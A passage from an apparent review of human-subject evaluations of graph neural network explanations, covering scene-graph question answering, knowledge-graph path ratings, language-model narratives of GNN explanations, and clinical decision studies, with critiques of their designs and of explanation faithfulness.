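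AIMLE was also about as accurate with two objects (94.26%) as with six (94.18%). This is surprising for questions that involve three objects, such as the one about the red object left of the girl with the hamburger, but many questions may need only one or two. Accuracy broken down by the number of objects a question needs would be more informative.

Researchers could easily test for mixing by deleting every unselected object from the scene graph before the model computes any vectors. With only $k$ objects left, the model would have to select the same ones again, so any change in its answer would come from information that the deleted objects had passed on. This test would not detect a code, but the Extension Sufficiency Test could.

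### Sixty people and many ties

Tilli and Vu recruited 60 participants online to find out which subgraphs people prefer, and gave each of them 18 comparisons. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the model's answer and the correct answer. They also saw two copies of the scene graph, each showing the objects that one of two methods had selected. Both copies always showed the same number of objects. Of the 1,080 comparisons, 473 ended in a tie.

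| Method | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred | Preferred, excluding ties | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMLE | 226 | 339 | 155 | 59% | 0.17 |
| SIMPLE | 200 | 257 | 263 | 43% | −0.07 |
| IMLE | 181 | 350 | 189 | 49% | −0.10 |

The last column comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each method from the outcomes of the comparisons. Tilli and Vu gave each tie a sixth of the usual weight. AIMLE comes first either way, but the order of the other two is doubtful. The model puts SIMPLE slightly ahead of IMLE, although participants preferred IMLE in a larger share of its decided comparisons.

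Tilli and Vu report that both co-occurrence scores rank the methods as people do, with a rank correlation of 1. Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so a score unrelated to people's preferences would match their ranking one time in six. If SIMPLE and IMLE swapped places in one of the rankings, the correlation would fall to 0.5.

The instructions may also have made participants more likely to agree with the co-occurrence scores. They told participants to consider the question and answer and judge whether the selected objects captured the relevant information. The scores approximate the same judgement by matching words. The display showed edges but not their names, so participants couldn't check whether the model had selected "holding" or "behind". Even with many more methods, a strong correlation would show only that matching words can substitute for asking people about relevance.

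### Rating paths through a knowledge graph

People gave much lower ratings to explanations from models that combine text with a knowledge graph. Raman and colleagues, who had found that these models could stay accurate with badly corrupted graphs, tested the explanations of one of them, MHGRN. For each condition, they sampled 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. They then took the path through ConceptNet that received the most attention for each possible answer. Three people rated whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and answer (usability), and the researchers took the majority view. Both scales run from 0 to 1:

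| Questions | Graph | Readability | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Original | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA | Corrupted | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA | Original | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA | Corrupted | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The raters found few of the paths relevant, whether the facts in them were true or false. One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The original graph supplied the path "print, antonym, handwritten". The corrupted graph replaced "antonym" with "not desires", so the path no longer made sense.

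The raters agreed only slightly (Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the small differences in usability mean little. The ratings may be low partly because of which paths were chosen. CommonsenseQA offers five possible answers per question, so four of every five paths lead to an answer that the model did not choose, and there may be no sensible path to a wrong answer.

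Raman and colleagues conclude that people and these models process knowledge graphs quite differently. The ratings fit that conclusion, but they measure only how plausible people find the paths. A path with a high attention weight may also have had little effect on the answer, so a path that people find unhelpful doesn't necessarily show how the model reasoned.

### Making explanations more convincing

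Explanations that people find hard to read can be turned into prose. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) gave GNNExplainer's output to the language model GPT-4o, which wrote a short account of each prediction. Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for understandability rose from 3.3 with GNNExplainer's graph and feature scores to 4.3 with the text, and the average for convincingness rose from 3.2 to 3.8. Nineteen of the 20 called the text a useful addition.

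The text may be more convincing partly because it contains reasons that didn't come from the GNN. In one example, a GNN predicts that a basketball player has a high salary, and GNNExplainer lists the number of games played as an important feature. GPT-4o adds that playing more games "often signals competence and reliability". This is a sensible guess about basketball, but GNNExplainer hadn't identified why the feature mattered to the GNN. The text also presents the player's social connections as support for the prediction, although one of the heavily weighted connections is to a player with a low salary. Participants rated their impressions of the explanations and never had to predict what the GNN would do.

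*GnnXemplar* (2025) asked people whether a written rule or a drawn subgraph better helped them understand a GNN. It points out that a drawing can't display a feature vector with 128 entries. Multimodal graphs have the same problem, since their vectors for image regions and text are often much longer.

People can take faithfulness into account when they can see it. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed ten people a citation graph, a subgraph as the explanation, and the GNN's predicted probabilities for each. Participants were more willing to accept subgraphs that reproduced the original prediction well. They were also more likely to see a part of the subgraph as a cause if removing it changed the prediction a lot. The sample was small and the graph wasn't multimodal, but the display would be easy to copy. A question-answering model could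 show its answer from the highlighted objects alone next to its answer from the whole scene graph, so users could see any difference.

### Predicting what a model will do

Forward simulation tests understanding more directly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such an experiment with time series instead of graphs. Participants see a plot with a heat map over it and predict which of two classes an AI will choose. The researchers vary how much of the heat map covers the part of the plot that determines the class, from 55% to 100%. Participants learn the AI's answers during training but not during the test.

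Tilli and Vu's participants saw the model's answer, so the study can't show whether the subgraph would have helped people predict it. Hiding the answer wouldn't be enough to test this. If the display highlights a frisbee and the question asks what the person is holding, participants can guess "frisbee" without understanding the model.

Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as a test in which people see an input, the output and the explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. After seeing the answer "frisbee", for example, they might predict the model's answer when "holding" is changed to "behind". If the model doesn't use relations, its answer will stay the same. A thick line between the person and the frisbee would then lead people to predict wrongly that the answer changes, and their errors would show that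 the drawing is misleading.

Such experiments seem to be very rare for graph explanations, and there may be none for multimodal GNNs. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) warns that user studies take a lot of money, time and effort and may still not produce the desired outcome. Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its full title that the models can bypass the explanations. For instance, a language model might answer the question about the frisbee without using the explanation.

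*Visual Analysis of Scene-Graph-Based Visual Question Answering* (Schäfer, Künzel and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool for finding and correcting a model's mistakes. Comparing how many mistakes people find with and without the highlighted graph would be a good way to measure whether its explanations help. *molIEreVIS* describes similar tools for research on new uses for existing drugs. In one of them, HypoChainer, experts can ask a language model why a GNN made a prediction, and the response draws on connections in the knowledge graph. That response could be a good argument for a drug even if the GNN ranked it highly for other reasons.

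### Clinicians and graph explanations

In medicine, the lack of user tests extends beyond graph models. The systematic review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of AI for medical imaging. Only two showed explanations to the people using the system, and none tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

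*Enhancing chronic disease management* reports that trust in a graph-based diagnostic system rose from 67% to 94% among 15 physicians when they saw which features had influenced its recommendations. Greater trust isn't evidence of better decisions. It would be an improvement if the physicians trusted correct recommendations more and wrong ones less, but if they trusted both more, the explanations could lead them to accept more mistakes.

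A small study of hip replacement risk shows how preferences can conflict with faithfulness. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a convolutional network that reads a patient's health record as a graph of clinical codes, whose edges show the time between visits. Seven clinicians compared four kinds of explanation for each of five patients. A method called fm-act received 15 of the 35 votes for easiest to interpret, more than any other.

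The researchers also added random noise to the network's weights to see how much each explanation changed. An explanation that reflects the network should change a lot. The average change was 0.03 for the version of fm-act illustrated in the paper and 4.40 for the illustrated version of edge-act, a method that highlights edges. The explanation that clinicians found easiest to read may therefore have reflected little of what the network had learned.

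Six of the seven clinicians said the graphs helped them understand the model's decisions at least slightly, but only two considered them useful for clinical decisions. Satisfaction fell as patients' histories got longer, and the feedback suggested the graphs were too crowded for a short appointment. One clinician questioned the model's connection between high blood pressure and hip replacement. Questions like this could help uncover errors, although the study didn't test whether they did.

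The most encouraging result comes from *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024). Huang, Chandak and colleagues trained TxGNN, a GNN that suggests new uses for existing drugs, on a medical knowledge graph with about 8 million edges. Its explanations are paths that connect a drug to a disease through genes and other medical concepts. Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged whether 16 of its predictions were correct. With explanations, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, but they took longer.

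This tests a real decision, but 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so someone who accepted every prediction would be right 75% of the time. If participants without explanations accepted half of the predictions at random, they would be right 50% of the time. If seeing the explanations then led them to accept every prediction, their accuracy would rise by half, about as much as in the study, even though they were no better at spotting mistakes. Separate results for the four wrong predictions would show whether this happened.

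Huang and colleagues also tested the explanations' faithfulness. When TxGNN used only the edges that its explainer scored above 0.5, performance fell only from 0.890 to 0.886, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With only the remaining edges, it fell to 0.628. The high-scoring edges numbered about 1.2 million, or 14.9% of the graph, while a participant saw only a few short paths. The test therefore supports the explainer's scores overall, but it doesn't establish that the paths on the screen were enough to produce a particular prediction.

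TxGNN's participants saw its predictions with and without explanations. Also testing them without the system would show whether experts do better with it than on their own. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* made this comparison for insulin doses. Eight clinicians made decisions without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and an explanation. The same experiment with a multimodal graph model should include enough wrong recommendations to show whether explanations help clinicians reject them.
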